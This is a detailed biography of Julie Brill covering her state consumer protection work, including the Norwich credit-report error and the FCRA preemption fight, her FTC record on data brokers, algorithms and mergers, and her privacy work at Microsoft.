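# Julie Brill: state consumer protection lawyer, Federal Trade Commissioner and Microsoft privacy chief

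## Career in outline, and work for state attorneys general, 1985 to 2010

Julie Brill is an American lawyer who enforced consumer protection law for two states, sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and then ran privacy at Microsoft. She now advises companies on privacy and on AI governance, the laws, company rules and checks that control how organisations build and use AI systems. Dates up to 2009 come from her Senate hearing questionnaire, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the Department of Transportation, the Department of Commerce* (2010). Details of her later private-sector posts come from her biographies at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and at her present firm, Manatt (*Julie Brill*).

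| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Oct 1985 – Oct 1986 | Law clerk to Judge Franklin S. Billings Jr., US District Court for Vermont |
| Jan 1987 – June 1988 | Litigation associate, Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, New York |
| June 1988 – July 1990 | Assistant attorney general, civil division, Vermont |
| July 1990 – Oct 1991 | General counsel, Vermont Department of Banking, Insurance and Securities |
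| Oct 1991 – Feb 2009 | Assistant attorney general for consumer protection and antitrust, Vermont |
| Feb 2009 – 2010 | Senior deputy attorney general and head of consumer protection and antitrust, North Carolina |
| April 2010 – March 2016 | Commissioner, FTC |
| 2016 – 2017 | Partner, Hogan Lovells |
| 2017 – 2025 | Corporate vice president and chief privacy officer, Microsoft |
| Since Microsoft | National advisor, Manatt; board member, Ethyca; expert in residence, Harvard Law School |

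### The legal tools

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, whose office sues companies that cheat or mislead consumers. These offices have fewer lawyers than federal agencies but a broader mandate. Brill told NYU Law Magazine in *Consumer Guardian* (2014) that this gave her a lot of responsibility early on.

The FTC does similar work for the whole country, and shares the enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department. It is designed to have five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Their terms last seven years (Morgan Lewis, *Senate Committee Approves Nomination of Julie Brill and Edith Ramirez*, 2010). Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and state laws use similar words. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's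 choice. A practice can be unfair without deceiving anyone, if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit to them or to competition outweighs. The United States has no general privacy statute, so most of its privacy enforcement relies on this ban. By January 2016, the FTC had used it in nearly 100 privacy and data security cases (Brill, *Privacy and Data Security in the Age of Big Data*, 2016). Many such cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing.

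The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 is narrower and more exact. It governs credit bureaus, the companies that compile files on how people pay their debts and sell reports on them to lenders, insurers and employers. Howard Beales, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explained the law at a hearing recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003). A credit bureau may release a report only for purposes the law permits, and it must follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible. A lender who turns someone down because of a report has to tell them so. That notice prompts people to check their files and dispute mistakes, so the law relies heavily on consumers to find errors.

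Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under the FCRA, states may add their own protections if these are consistent with the act, except in certain areas where Congress preempted state law in 1996.

### Training and first posts

Brill graduated from Princeton with a degree in economics in 1981 and considered both a doctorate in the subject and law school. According to NYU Law's *Alumna of the Month November 2010* (2010), she chose law because of the Root-Tilden scholarship, which paid for three years at New York University's law school in return for a demonstrated commitment to public service. She took a year off to interview Guatemalan refugees in Chiapas, Mexico, and graduated in 1985. She continued to work on human rights on the side, writing two reports on South Korea for Asia Watch in 1987 and 1988.

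After the clerkship and about eighteen months at Paul, Weiss, Brill joined the Vermont attorney general's office in 1988. In her first job there, she mostly advised state agencies on matters such as housing and employment discrimination. She was also lead counsel in an antitrust action over a merger involving Vermont's two largest supermarket chains, and negotiated the entry of another chain to maintain competition.

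### The Norwich tax records

Brill has told the story of her first consumer protection case in several places, and the versions do not quite agree. In *Defending The Digital Consumer* (Golden, 2015), she said she received a stack of phone messages about credit reports from all over Vermont as she walked in to start the job. She and others in the state then found that the big credit bureaus had misread Vermont's tax records and marked hundreds of people as "tax deadbeats".

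*Consumer Enemy No. 1*, a magazine article from autumn 1991 that circulates online in an unsigned copy, is the fullest account of what went wrong and the only source for the details that follow. In July 1991 a banker called Karen Porter, the clerk of Norwich, a town of about 3,000 people, to ask whether a local doctor who wanted a car loan had paid off a tax debt. The doctor had no tax debt. Porter received two similar calls the same day. Over the next week she called TRW, one of the three large credit bureaus, which later became Experian, six times, and said that no supervisor called back. TRW contacted her after she got a story into the local paper.

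TRW had relied on a contractor, National Data Retrieval of Norcross, Georgia, for the town's tax records. The contractor had entered Norwich's list of taxpayers as a list of people who owed tax, so all 1,500 appeared as defaulters. Its spokesman claimed that Porter had given its agent the wrong book, which she denied. TRW said that only three people had applied for credit before it corrected the files, but several residents reported problems, and the error seems to have reached Woodstock and other towns. TRW eventually deleted its tax-lien data for Vermont, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Maine.

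In July 1991 Brill was still general counsel at the banking department. She moved to consumer protection in October, after the story had become national news. So Porter found the error, and NYU Law is too generous in crediting the discovery to Brill and her staff, unless it means they discovered how widespread the error was. NYU Law says it affected hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, and blames contractors working for the bureaus in general, while the magazine mentioned only TRW's.

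Vermont's attorney general, Jeffrey Amestoy, said that autumn that he would probably sue. Other states had already done so. Six sued TRW in July, according to Time's *Assaulting Our Privacy*, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Credit Bureaus' Tardy Rush to Aid Consumer*, put the summer's total at thirteen. TRW settled with the FTC on 10 December 1991. The consent order that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas entered in *FTC v. TRW Inc* (1991) is typical of its kind. The parties agreed to it "without trial or adjudication of any issue of fact or law", and TRW accepted only for the purposes of the order that the complaint stated a valid claim under the FCRA. An editor's note to a reprint of the *Consent Order* (1991) lists nineteen states whose attorneys general reached an agreement with TRW, but Vermont is not among them. It remains unclear whether Amestoy sued and, if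 he did, what the bureaus accepted in Vermont, although at least one online biography of Brill says the affair led to a major settlement.

Brill told Congress in 2003 that the Vermont legislature had passed its credit reporting law because of the episode. The legislature dates the act to its 1992 session. Residents can get one free credit report a year from each bureau. Others need a person's consent to obtain their report, with exceptions listed by the Vermont Department of Public Service, including court orders, direct-mail offers of credit and the collection of overdue state taxes.

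Norwich was probably a vivid example in a campaign already under way, so its effect on federal law is easy to overstate. By autumn 1991, Congress had been holding hearings on the FCRA for several years, and credit reports were the FTC's leading subject of consumer complaints. The Vermonter due to testify in Washington that autumn was Porter. NYU Law says that Brill testified to Congress about the bureaus in the mid-1990s and that the Vermont investigation helped bring about the 1996 revision of the FCRA. But when the Senate Commerce Committee asked her in 2009 for every occasion on which she had testified, orally or in writing, she listed two, both in June 2003.

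The 1996 amendments also did not go as far as Vermont had. Consumer advocates wanted free reports for everyone. Congress instead capped the price at $8, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse explains in *Free Credit Reports to End*, and gave free reports to some groups, such as unemployed people and victims of credit fraud. People whom a lender had refused now had 60 days to claim a free copy, up from 30. These changes would have done little for residents of Norwich, who would have had to pay to inspect files they had no reason to doubt or wait for a bank to turn them down. The consumer group PIRG, which had been testing reports since 1991, still described errors as a serious problem in *Mistakes Do Happen 1998* (1998).

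### One national rule or many

The same amendments barred states from legislating in seven areas, including pre-screened credit offers, the duties of lenders who supply data, and data sharing among affiliated companies. The bar was due to lapse on 1 January 2004, but banks and credit bureaus wanted it made permanent. Brill published two articles against it in 2003 and, on 4 June, made the same case to a House subcommittee on behalf of the National Association of Attorneys General.

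She first argued that there was no uniform system to preserve. Federal and state law already governed credit reporting together, and Congress had let existing state laws stand in four of the seven areas, so only three were truly closed to state law. She then argued that strict laws had not hurt the states that had them. Vermont had the second-lowest car loan rates of 51 jurisdictions. In ten days of the state's three main newspapers, her office had found plenty of advertisements for instant credit and zero-percent financing, which she brought on poster boards. She concluded that Congress should let the bar lapse and allow states to continue serving as "laboratories of democracy". She also wanted a higher federal minimum, with free reports, disclosure of credit scores, and notice and choice before affiliates shared data.

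Dolores Smith of the Federal Reserve gave the opposing case at the same hearing. Lenders calculate credit scores from bureau data. If each state set its own rules for what lenders report and what a file may contain, the data would no longer be comparable and the scores would predict risk less well. Some borrowers would then pay more or get no loan. A single set of rules also let a bank operate the same way everywhere. The existing system was worth protecting, since Hunt (2005), in *A Century of Consumer Credit Reporting in America*, credits instant access to bureau files with cutting loan approval from a few weeks to a few minutes. The most awkward witness for Brill was Joseph Smith, North Carolina's banking commissioner, who spoke for the country's state bank supervisors. They generally opposed preemption but supported it in this case. Business groups feared losing a full percentage point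 of gross domestic product, according to a press report reposted as FreedomWorks' *Privacy Interests Debate Credit-Reporting Law*.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Brill's figures are decent evidence that a strict law in one small state does not visibly harm credit there, though car loan rates depend on much besides reporting law. The figures are little help in predicting what would happen if fifty states diverged at once, which the Federal Reserve feared. Smith described a chain of things that "could" happen but offered no measured harm from the differences between state laws that already existed.

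Brill lost on the main point. The FTC, which she would later join, had taken no position in June, but five weeks later it opposed her by supporting permanent national standards in the *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2003). That December, Congress made the preemptions of state law permanent. It also gave every American a free yearly credit report from each national bureau, which was the first item on Brill's list and already the law in Vermont.

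The dispute over how much states can still regulate has continued. Consumers Union (2013) argued that the 2003 revisions preempted state law only narrowly and left much that states could do. A trial judge later held that the FCRA broadly blocked state laws on the content of credit reports, but a federal appeals court reversed the ruling in 2022, a setback that CDIA (2023), the bureaus' trade association, acknowledged in a court filing. Brill later cited the FCRA at the FTC as a model for regulating data brokers and consumer scoring. In 2025 she returned to the role of the states with a forecast about their AI laws.

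### Other work for the states

Brill also worked on many matters besides credit reporting. The descriptions here are her own, from the Senate questionnaire she completed while seeking confirmation as a commissioner. She managed Vermont's litigation against the tobacco industry and was co-lead litigator in a suit by several states against R.J. Reynolds over its claims that new cigarettes carried "reduced risk". The case went to a five-week trial in Burlington in October 2008 and January 2009. She also worked with a small group of lawyers from other states on suits against drug companies, one of which led to a $28 million programme of counter-advertising, and she defended Vermont's pharmaceutical laws when the industry challenged them in court.

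Brill did most of her privacy work through the National Association of Attorneys General, where she co-chaired the privacy working group. The group drew up the states' positions for Congress and federal regulators. It also worked on state bills about security breaches, the protection of Social Security numbers, and the security freeze, which lets consumers block access to their credit files so that thieves cannot open accounts in their names. Brill sat on the committees that ran the states' joint investigations of security breaches at the retailer TJ Maxx and at ChoicePoint, a data broker (a company that collects personal data from many sources and sells it).

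### North Carolina and the nomination

Some biographies date her move to North Carolina to 2008. In her questionnaire, she gave the date as February 2009, which fits the end of the Reynolds trial, and *Ramirez and Brill Confirmed as FTC Commissioners* (2010), a law firm's note from the time, gives the same month. She became senior deputy attorney general and chief of the consumer protection and antitrust division under Attorney General Roy Cooper. The division had about 60 staff, roughly as many as the entire Vermont office. She worked on foreclosure procedures, debt collection law and predatory lending during the financial crisis, as well as on utility rates. She named no individual North Carolina case as hers, and she had held the post for only nine months when President Obama nominated her to the FTC in November 2009.

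At the hearing on 15 December, the committee's chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, said he hoped she would bring the FTC and the state attorneys general closer together. Its senior Republican, Kay Bailey Hutchison, was worried about plans to expand the agency's powers. Brill said her top priority would be frauds exploiting the crisis, such as foreclosure "rescue" schemes and bogus government grants. In the questionnaire she named two more challenges for the agency. One was "pay for delay", in which the maker of a branded drug pays a rival to keep a cheaper generic version off the market. The other was online advertising based on people's browsing behaviour, which she thought consumers were "largely unaware" of.

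The committee approved her two days later, and on 3 March 2010 the Senate unanimously confirmed her and Edith Ramirez. They brought the commission to its full five members and gave Democratic appointees a 3–2 majority, as Next TV reported in *Senate Confirms Brill, Ramirez To FTC*. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, who was pressing the government to look harder at online marketing, told the outlet he hoped she would be an ally.

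## Federal Trade Commissioner, 2010 to 2016: data brokers, algorithms and mergers

An FTC commissioner has one vote on the agency's cases and reports. She can also give speeches and write separate opinions, neither of which is binding. Brill did both often, and she first made her best-known proposal in a speech, without a Commission vote.

### Reclaim Your Name

Brill announced the plan on 26 June 2013 in a keynote address, *Reclaim Your Name* (2013). Edward Snowden's first disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA) had appeared three weeks earlier, and she wanted people to ask the same questions about companies that they were asking about the government.

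Brill called on data brokers to build a single website where people could find out how brokers collect and use data. People could also see what brokers held about them, stop brokers from selling it for marketing, and correct errors in data that companies used for "substantive decisions" such as credit, insurance and employment. Participating brokers would offer clearer notice and more choice for sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation. Brill wanted Congress to require similar rights, but thought the industry could start at once. She had been asking for such a site for over a year, and a few leading brokers had shown "some interest".

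The rights resemble those people have over their credit reports under the FCRA, which Brill knew well from the Vermont tax-records case. She complained that the act applies only to certain uses of data, and that companies were finding new uses just outside it. One broker, eBureau, ranked potential customers so that businesses could decide whom to approach and on what terms. The ranking arguably counted as marketing, because it did not settle whether an applicant qualified for a loan. But if lenders sold mainly online, it could determine which loans people saw. Because no lender had refused them, they would get no notice telling them to check their files. Brill also pointed to companies that judged whether a customer was a likely fraudster, or unsuitable for a school or dating service.

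Brill doubted that consent could fill the gap. The retailer Target had worked out from ordinary purchases which customers were pregnant, and sent them coupons. Brill compared this with Artemis, a Toronto hospital project that analysed the vital signs of premature babies to catch infections early. Parents expect a hospital to collect such data and can agree to it, but a shopper has no reason to expect that buying lotion will lead to a prediction about her health. Brill thought a sign in the shop explaining this would alarm most people. She had no evidence that Target sold its predictions, but some data brokers reportedly sold lists of people with cancer or depression that included the medications they took.

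Brokers often replied that they removed names and addresses. Brill answered that phones and laptops carry their own identifiers, and that researchers had identified individuals with 95 percent accuracy from four points of location data. She wanted companies to remove as many identifying details as they could, promise publicly not to restore them, and contractually require anyone who received the data to do the same.

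The Direct Marketing Association (DMA), which had been discussing transparency with her, said the announcement surprised it. In August she repeated the proposal in the Washington Post, and the association's chief executive, Linda Woolley, wrote back. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2013), Woolley accused Brill of "demonizing" marketers by comparing them with the NSA, and of dwelling on speculative harms while ignoring the benefits of personalised services. Woolley had a point about the comparison, since a marketing list does not give anyone the powers of a state. Her claim that the harms were speculative was weaker. Sandra Fulton of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) answered it with two cases in *Not Just the NSA* (2013). A man had lost a job offer after a mistake by the broker Acxiom, and criminals had taken more than $100,000 from a 92-year-old veteran they found through marketing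 lists. The veteran's case is better evidence of the gap Brill saw in the law, because the FCRA already covers hiring.

Fulton supported the plan as a first step but wanted Congress to act. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU's Northern California branch also supported it, but worried in *Reclaim Your Name* (2013) that it might leave out companies that deal directly with consumers, naming Facebook, Google and Microsoft, the company Brill would join four years later. Katherine Walecka, a Harvard law student, argued in *Reclaim Your Name* that a portal only helps people with the time, energy and internet access to use it, which the sick people on the brokers' lists might lack.

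The brokers never built the common website, though Acxiom went furthest on its own. The day before the speech, it announced it would open its files, and it later launched a site, About the Data, that showed people portions of their marketing profiles, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Commissioner Brill and the Broader Privacy Call to Arms*. Brill praised the effort that October but called it only a starting point (Grande 2013, *FTC's Brill Urges Data Brokers To Build On Acxiom's Effort*).

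### The 2014 data broker report

The FTC adopted the idea of a central website in May 2014, when it recommended that Congress require one. In December 2012, it had ordered nine data brokers, including Acxiom and eBureau, to hand over information. It approved the resulting report 4–0, with Terrell McSweeny not participating.

The FTC (2014) found that the nine brokers it studied held billions of pieces of data covering nearly every American consumer. One had information on 1.4 billion transactions, and another added more than 3 billion data points to its files each month. Seven of the nine had shared data with another broker in the study, so a person who found an error might have to trace it through several companies. In 2012, the nine earned about $426 million from the products in the study, including over $196 million from marketing.

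Brokers also sorted people into groups. "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers" contained many low-income Latinos and African Americans, while "Rural Everlasting" covered single people over 66 with little education or wealth. The same label could help or hurt someone. A motorcycle dealer might offer discounts to a "Biker Enthusiast", while an insurer might consider the same person a risk.

The Commission proposed different rules for three kinds of product.

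| Product | What the Commission asked Congress to consider requiring |
|---|---|
| Marketing | A central portal, access to data, opt-outs, and disclosure of sources and inferences; notice and choice from retailers that pass data on, with express consent for sensitive data |
| Risk mitigation (checking identity and detecting fraud) | Companies that restrict a transaction must name the broker they relied on; brokers must offer access and, where appropriate, correction |
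| People search | Access, opt-outs, and disclosure of original sources and of what an opt-out fails to cover |

Brill voted for all of this and asked for more in a separate statement, *Data Brokers* (2014). She wanted the law to make brokers take reasonable steps to stop clients from using their products unlawfully, for example by verifying clients' identities and monitoring them. The Commission had only encouraged this as good practice. She also wanted brokers to check that their sources had obtained proper consent. Both duties would have moved work from consumers, who cannot see where their data goes, to companies that can. One of her examples was a score that averages the credit scores of five to 15 neighbouring households. A person can do little to improve such a score, and it may track ethnicity closely.

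Privacy groups thought the Commission had been timid. In *FTC Report on Data Brokers Fails to Address Consumer Privacy Concerns* (2014), the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the Commission's proposals modest and noted that Brill had sought stronger safeguards. The industry was mostly unconcerned, according to Pfeifle's *Industry Reaction to FTC Data Brokers Report*. Acxiom's privacy chief said its own code already covered most of the recommendations. Stuart Pratt, who led the credit bureaus' trade association, said fraud products only raised a "yellow flag" that prompted a further check. The DMA stressed that after two years of inquiry the FTC had found "no actual harm to consumers". Brill replied that there were "more aggressive players out there". She also acknowledged that some of the practices were not necessarily unfair or deceptive, which was why she wanted legislation.

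The DMA was right about the FTC's findings, but the FTC had not really looked for harm. That September Brill pointed out, in *Remarks at the FTC Workshop on "Big Data"* (2014), that the report had not tried to analyse the potential harm of profiling poor or minority communities. In December the FTC sued LeapLab, a broker outside the study, over the sale of sensitive information to third parties who then victimised consumers. Brill had also warned about breaches in 2013. More recently, a congressional investigation estimated that breaches at data brokers had cost consumers $20 billion through identity theft, according to The Markup's *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions* (2026), though this estimate doesn't measure how often marketers misuse their lists.

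### Data broker law since

Congress has not enacted the Commission's scheme. Senators Rockefeller and Markey introduced a bill in early 2014 that would have let people see their data, correct it and opt out, but it did not pass. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to treat many data brokers as credit bureaus under the FCRA, which would have closed part of the gap Brill had identified. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025. In June 2026 a House committee was still arguing over a Republican draft of a general privacy law. Opponents said it favoured companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

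The states have done more. Vermont created the first state register of data brokers in 2018. California's Delete Act of 2023 went much further and led to the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which has taken requests from residents since January 2026. Brokers had to start processing them on 1 August. *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), published by Manatt, the law firm that Brill now advises, explains that a resident files only one request. At least every 45 days, each registered broker collects the list of requests, compares it with its own records and deletes any matching data, including inferences. A broker that ignores a request risks a fine of $200 per person per day. Public records are exempt, as is information that people gave the company directly.

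DROP is close to Brill's single website, but it is compulsory and emphasizes deleting data, while she emphasized letting people see and correct it. By early October more than 550,000 people had signed up and over 650 brokers were on the register, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). At least 100 brokers had deleted data on 70 percent of those people. This is a striking result for one form, and far more than Acxiom's voluntary site offered. But those users are only about 1.4 percent of Californians, so Walecka's objection still holds. Registration is another weak point. In 2025 Privacy Rights Clearinghouse compared five state registers in *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* and found hundreds of brokers missing from some of them.

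### Scores and algorithms

Brill's views on automated decisions changed over three speeches in fifteen months. In September 2014 she was fairly optimistic about government scrutiny because it had worked before. The 2003 law that made the FCRA's preemptions permanent had also ordered the FTC and the Federal Reserve to study whether credit-based scores served as stand-ins for race or ethnicity. Both agencies found that the scores largely did not, which reassured consumers and companies. Brill wanted the agencies to "devote serious resources" to newer kinds of scores and urged companies to start checking their own.

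In a footnote to that speech, Brill noted that the FTC had found a small proxy effect for African Americans and Hispanics. Five months later, in *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms* (2015), she left this out and said only that the scores had not served as a proxy. She had also become less hopeful about official studies. The FTC had needed nearly four years to examine one use of one type of score, an approach she said "doesn't scale".

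She suggested dividing the work instead. Consumers should control the data that goes into algorithms, through portals like the one she had proposed for brokers. Technologists should build the tools and look for signs that a system disadvantages some groups. Companies should examine the results of their own analytics, and the FTC should bring cases and encourage good practice. She thought the data going in and the decisions coming out mattered more to consumers than the algorithm itself.

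She described another gap in the FCRA. An insurer that buys a credit report has to follow the act, but if it asks drivers to install a sensor in their cars and sets premiums from the readings, the act does not apply, because the insurer collected the data for itself. Cheap sensors would make this more common.

In a December 2015 speech, which the FTC published as *Transparency, Trust, and Consumer Protection in a Complex World* (2015), Brill argued that looking inside hundreds of scoring algorithms would reveal little about whether they discriminated in practice. Outsiders might see which facts a company used and how much weight it gave each one, but these details could be abstract and change quickly. She therefore preferred to test the algorithms' effects. Because outside researchers found such testing laborious, she said companies should do more to find out whether their analytics had "unfair,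 unethical, or discriminatory effects".

This was largely a concession to the common objection that the public would struggle to understand a published algorithm, that the algorithm would keep changing, and that nobody had settled whether to judge fairness by the inputs, the outputs or the eventual effects. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) set out this objection in an article on the speech. Brill answered that companies still owed people openness about the data they collected, and should check the effects themselves in the meantime. She continued to want legislation.

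Her case for testing effects is persuasive, but her reliance on companies to do it is less so. A company that finds discrimination in its own system has a reason to keep quiet, and Brill did not propose that companies publish their results. She also recognised that many companies would lack the data to run a proper test. An advertising network may know a person's email address and apps but not their race, and guessing it would create more of the sensitive profiles that Brill objected to. She took this position because regulators had limited capacity, a problem she raised again after she left Microsoft.

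### Do Not Track and Google

The Commission's staff proposed Do Not Track in 2010, and the Commission endorsed it in 2012. Users would set a preference once in their browser to stop companies from both collecting data about their browsing and showing them targeted advertisements. Brill promoted it as a way to limit new tracking and as the companion to Reclaim Your Name, which would deal with data that brokers already held. Major browsers added the signal, but websites could ignore it. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, closed in 2019 without gaining the industry's support.

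The Commission had more success when a company broke a specific promise. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the browser's default settings would keep Google from tracking them for ads, but it placed tracking cookies on their devices anyway. A 2011 consent order barred Google from misrepresenting users' control over their data, so the FTC could seek a fine, which it usually cannot do for a first violation of Section 5. In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for breaking an FTC order. Brill voted with the 4–1 majority. J. Thomas Rosch dissented because the settlement let Google deny liability.

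### Data transfers from Europe

European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that protect it less well. Under Safe Harbor, an arrangement dating from 2000, American companies could receive such data if they publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles. A company that broke the promise committed a deceptive practice, so the FTC enforced the system.

The Commerce Department led the American side of the talks, while Brill mainly explained and defended the FTC's enforcement to European officials. According to Bracy's *Knocking Down Silos and Weaving the Tapestry* (2014), Brill's priorities in March 2014 included easing foreign concerns about American data practices. She argued that anger about government surveillance should not bring down Safe Harbor, an arrangement for commercial data. The EU's Court of Justice did not accept that separation and struck Safe Harbor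 down in October 2015, largely because American authorities could reach the data once companies had transferred it. Negotiators announced a replacement, Privacy Shield, in February 2016, weeks before Brill left the FTC. It took effect that summer and became part of the later disputes over transatlantic data.

### The ProMedica hospital merger

Brill wrote her most important competition opinion for the Commission in a hospital merger case. In August 2010 ProMedica, the largest hospital group in the Toledo area of Ohio, took over St. Luke's, an independent suburban hospital. The FTC challenged the deal, and an administrative judge ordered ProMedica to give up the hospital. ProMedica appealed to the commissioners, who ruled against it 4–0 in March 2012.

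Brill treated general inpatient care and obstetrics as separate markets because the University of Toledo's hospital, one of the competitors in the county, did not deliver babies.

| Share of market in Lucas County | General inpatient care | Obstetrics |
|---|---|---|
| ProMedica before the merger | 46.8% | 71.2% |
| St. Luke's | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Combined | 58.3% | 80.5% |

Regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. Under the guidelines of the time, they presumed harm if a merger raised the total by more than 200 points to above 2,500. This merger raised it by 1,078 to 4,391 in general care, and by 1,323 to 6,854 in obstetrics.

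The shares mattered because hospitals negotiate prices with insurers. Before the merger, an insurer that could not agree with ProMedica could still offer its members a network that included St. Luke's. Afterwards, the insurer would have a weaker alternative, so ProMedica could demand higher prices. ProMedica argued that St. Luke's was too weak financially to remain a serious competitor, but Brill found that the hospital had adequate reserves and had been gaining patients. The Commission rejected ProMedica's offer to keep St. Luke's but let it negotiate separately with insurers, and ordered ProMedica to sell the hospital.

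A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2014, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2015. St. Luke's became independent again in 2016. A later owner closed it in 2023. The closure gives some support to ProMedica's doubts about the hospital's future, although the hospital business had changed a great deal by then.

### The Express Scripts dissent

On 2 April 2012, a week after the ProMedica decision became public, the Commission voted 3–1 to close its investigation of Express Scripts' proposed $29 billion purchase of Medco and let the deal proceed without conditions. Brill cast the dissenting vote. Both companies were pharmacy benefit managers, which run prescription drug coverage for employers and insurers, negotiate discounts with drugmakers and decide what to pay pharmacies.

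The majority accepted that the new company would have more than 40 percent of the market. But it counted at least ten significant competitors and found that Express Scripts and Medco were not especially close rivals. Competition for large customers had been pushing profit margins down. UnitedHealth, Medco's biggest client, was moving the work to its own subsidiary, which the majority expected to become a stronger competitor. The majority also doubted that the merged company could force down payments to pharmacies in a way that harmed consumers.

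Brill thought the majority had counted the wrong competitors. She argued that the largest employers really had three choices and that the merger would leave them with two, Express Scripts and CVS Caremark. She also thought that new companies would find it hard to enter the market and that the promised savings were too small to make up for the lost competition. She believed the FTC had enough evidence to sue.

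Each side was partly right. UnitedHealth's subsidiary, now Optum Rx, became a major competitor, so the two-company market Brill predicted did not arrive. But the smaller companies did not keep the market open in the way the majority expected. The FTC began studying the industry in 2022 and reported in 2024 that the three largest managers handled nearly 80 percent of prescriptions. That share does not prove that the Medco merger raised prices, since the managers also grew in other ways and the FTC was not studying that deal. Melissa Holyoak, a commissioner who dissented from the 2024 report, complained that it did not establish how the managers had affected what consumers paid.

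The agency has nevertheless become much more suspicious of the business. In September 2024 it sued all three, alleging that they favoured insulin with high list prices because it brought them larger rebates. In January 2025 it reported that they had marked up certain specialty generic drugs at their own pharmacies by $7.3 billion over six years. Express Scripts settled the lawsuit in February 2026 and agreed to stop preferring the more expensive of two identical versions of a drug.

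## Hogan Lovells and Microsoft, 2016 to early 2025

Brill left the FTC on 31 March 2016 and joined the law firm Hogan Lovells the next day as a partner and co-director of its privacy and cybersecurity practice, where she succeeded Christopher Wolf. She advised companies on privacy, data breaches, cybersecurity and advertising. She also continued to defend Privacy Shield, the new arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Brill (2016) expected it to have an important, positive effect on Europeans' privacy. In *Julie Brill Advocates in Support of Privacy Shield*, first published by the news site EurActiv, she argued that cutting off data flows would hurt European consumers and businesses.

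### The job at Microsoft

On 28 April 2017 Microsoft (2017) announced that Brill would become corporate vice president and deputy general counsel for privacy and regulatory affairs, reporting to Brad Smith, its president and chief legal officer. The company said she would start that summer, and a biography for a Stanford law conference gives the month as August, though some biographies say she joined in 2018.

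From the start, Brill's job at Microsoft covered privacy, telecommunications regulation, corporate standards, internet governance, product accessibility and part of the company's online safety work. By December 2019 she was also chief privacy officer. Her later title was corporate vice president for global technology and regulatory policy. WBUR Festival described her as central to Microsoft's work on digital safety, responsible AI and "lawful access", meaning government demands for customers' data. Microsoft also had a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, so these job descriptions are weak evidence that Brill was responsible for the company's AI rules.

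### European rights for customers everywhere

Her first large task was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers organisations in the EU, and companies elsewhere that sell to people there or monitor their behaviour. An organisation needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests do not override. It may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and must first assess the risks if a use is likely to endanger people's rights. For the most serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

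The GDPR also gives individuals rights over their data. Four days before it took effect, Microsoft (2018) promised the main ones to all its consumer customers worldwide. These were the rights to find out what data the company held about them, correct it, delete it and take it to another service. Brill, who wrote the announcement, said more than 1,600 engineers had worked on GDPR projects. Customers could use an online privacy dashboard to see and delete their browsing and search history, location records, viewing history and data from Microsoft's health service.

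The promise applied to consumers, although Brill later told the Senate that Microsoft had extended the rights to "all of our customers". When an employer buys Microsoft's software, the employer usually decides what happens to its workers' data. Customers outside Europe also did not gain the GDPR's limits on collection or a European regulator to complain to. However, if Microsoft broke its promise, the FTC could treat that as deception.

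Brill regularly published figures for the dashboard.

| Period | People worldwide | People in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2018 | More than 5 million | About 2 million |
| May 2018 to May 2019 | More than 18 million | About 6.7 million |
| Total reported in November 2019 | More than 25 million | More than 10 million |
| Total reported in December 2019 | More than 28 million | More than 10 million |
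| 1 January to 18 September 2020 | More than 14.5 million | More than 4.5 million |

In September 2018 Brill wrote that American use of the dashboard "puts to rest the notion" that Americans care less about privacy than Europeans. The figures are too weak to support that claim, because they count everyone who opened the page, whatever they did there, and depend on how many customers Microsoft had in each country and how it promoted the tool. A news report reposted as MacSurfer's *Microsoft wants a US privacy law* compared the 18 million users with about 1.5 billion Windows devices and concluded that only 1 percent of Microsoft's users had changed their settings. That comparison is also imprecise, since devices are not people and visitors may have changed nothing, but it gives a rough sense of scale. Most customers never used the rights Microsoft had given them, as Brill herself later said.

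In November 2019, Brill announced in *Microsoft will honor California's new privacy rights throughout the United States* that the company would also extend the core rights in the California Consumer Privacy Act to all its US customers. The act, due to take effect on 1 January 2020, gave California residents the right to see and delete the data companies held about them and to stop companies from selling it. Brill acknowledged that many customers would find the GDPR controls they already had stronger than the Californian ones, so the practical change was small. The announcement mattered more as support for state legislation at a time when much of the industry was resisting it.

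### The case for a federal law

Microsoft had called for a national privacy law since 2005. Brill made the company's case to the Senate Commerce Committee on 4 December 2019, in *Written Testimony of Julie Brill* (2019). She wanted a law built on transparency, consumer control, strong enforcement and especially corporate responsibility.

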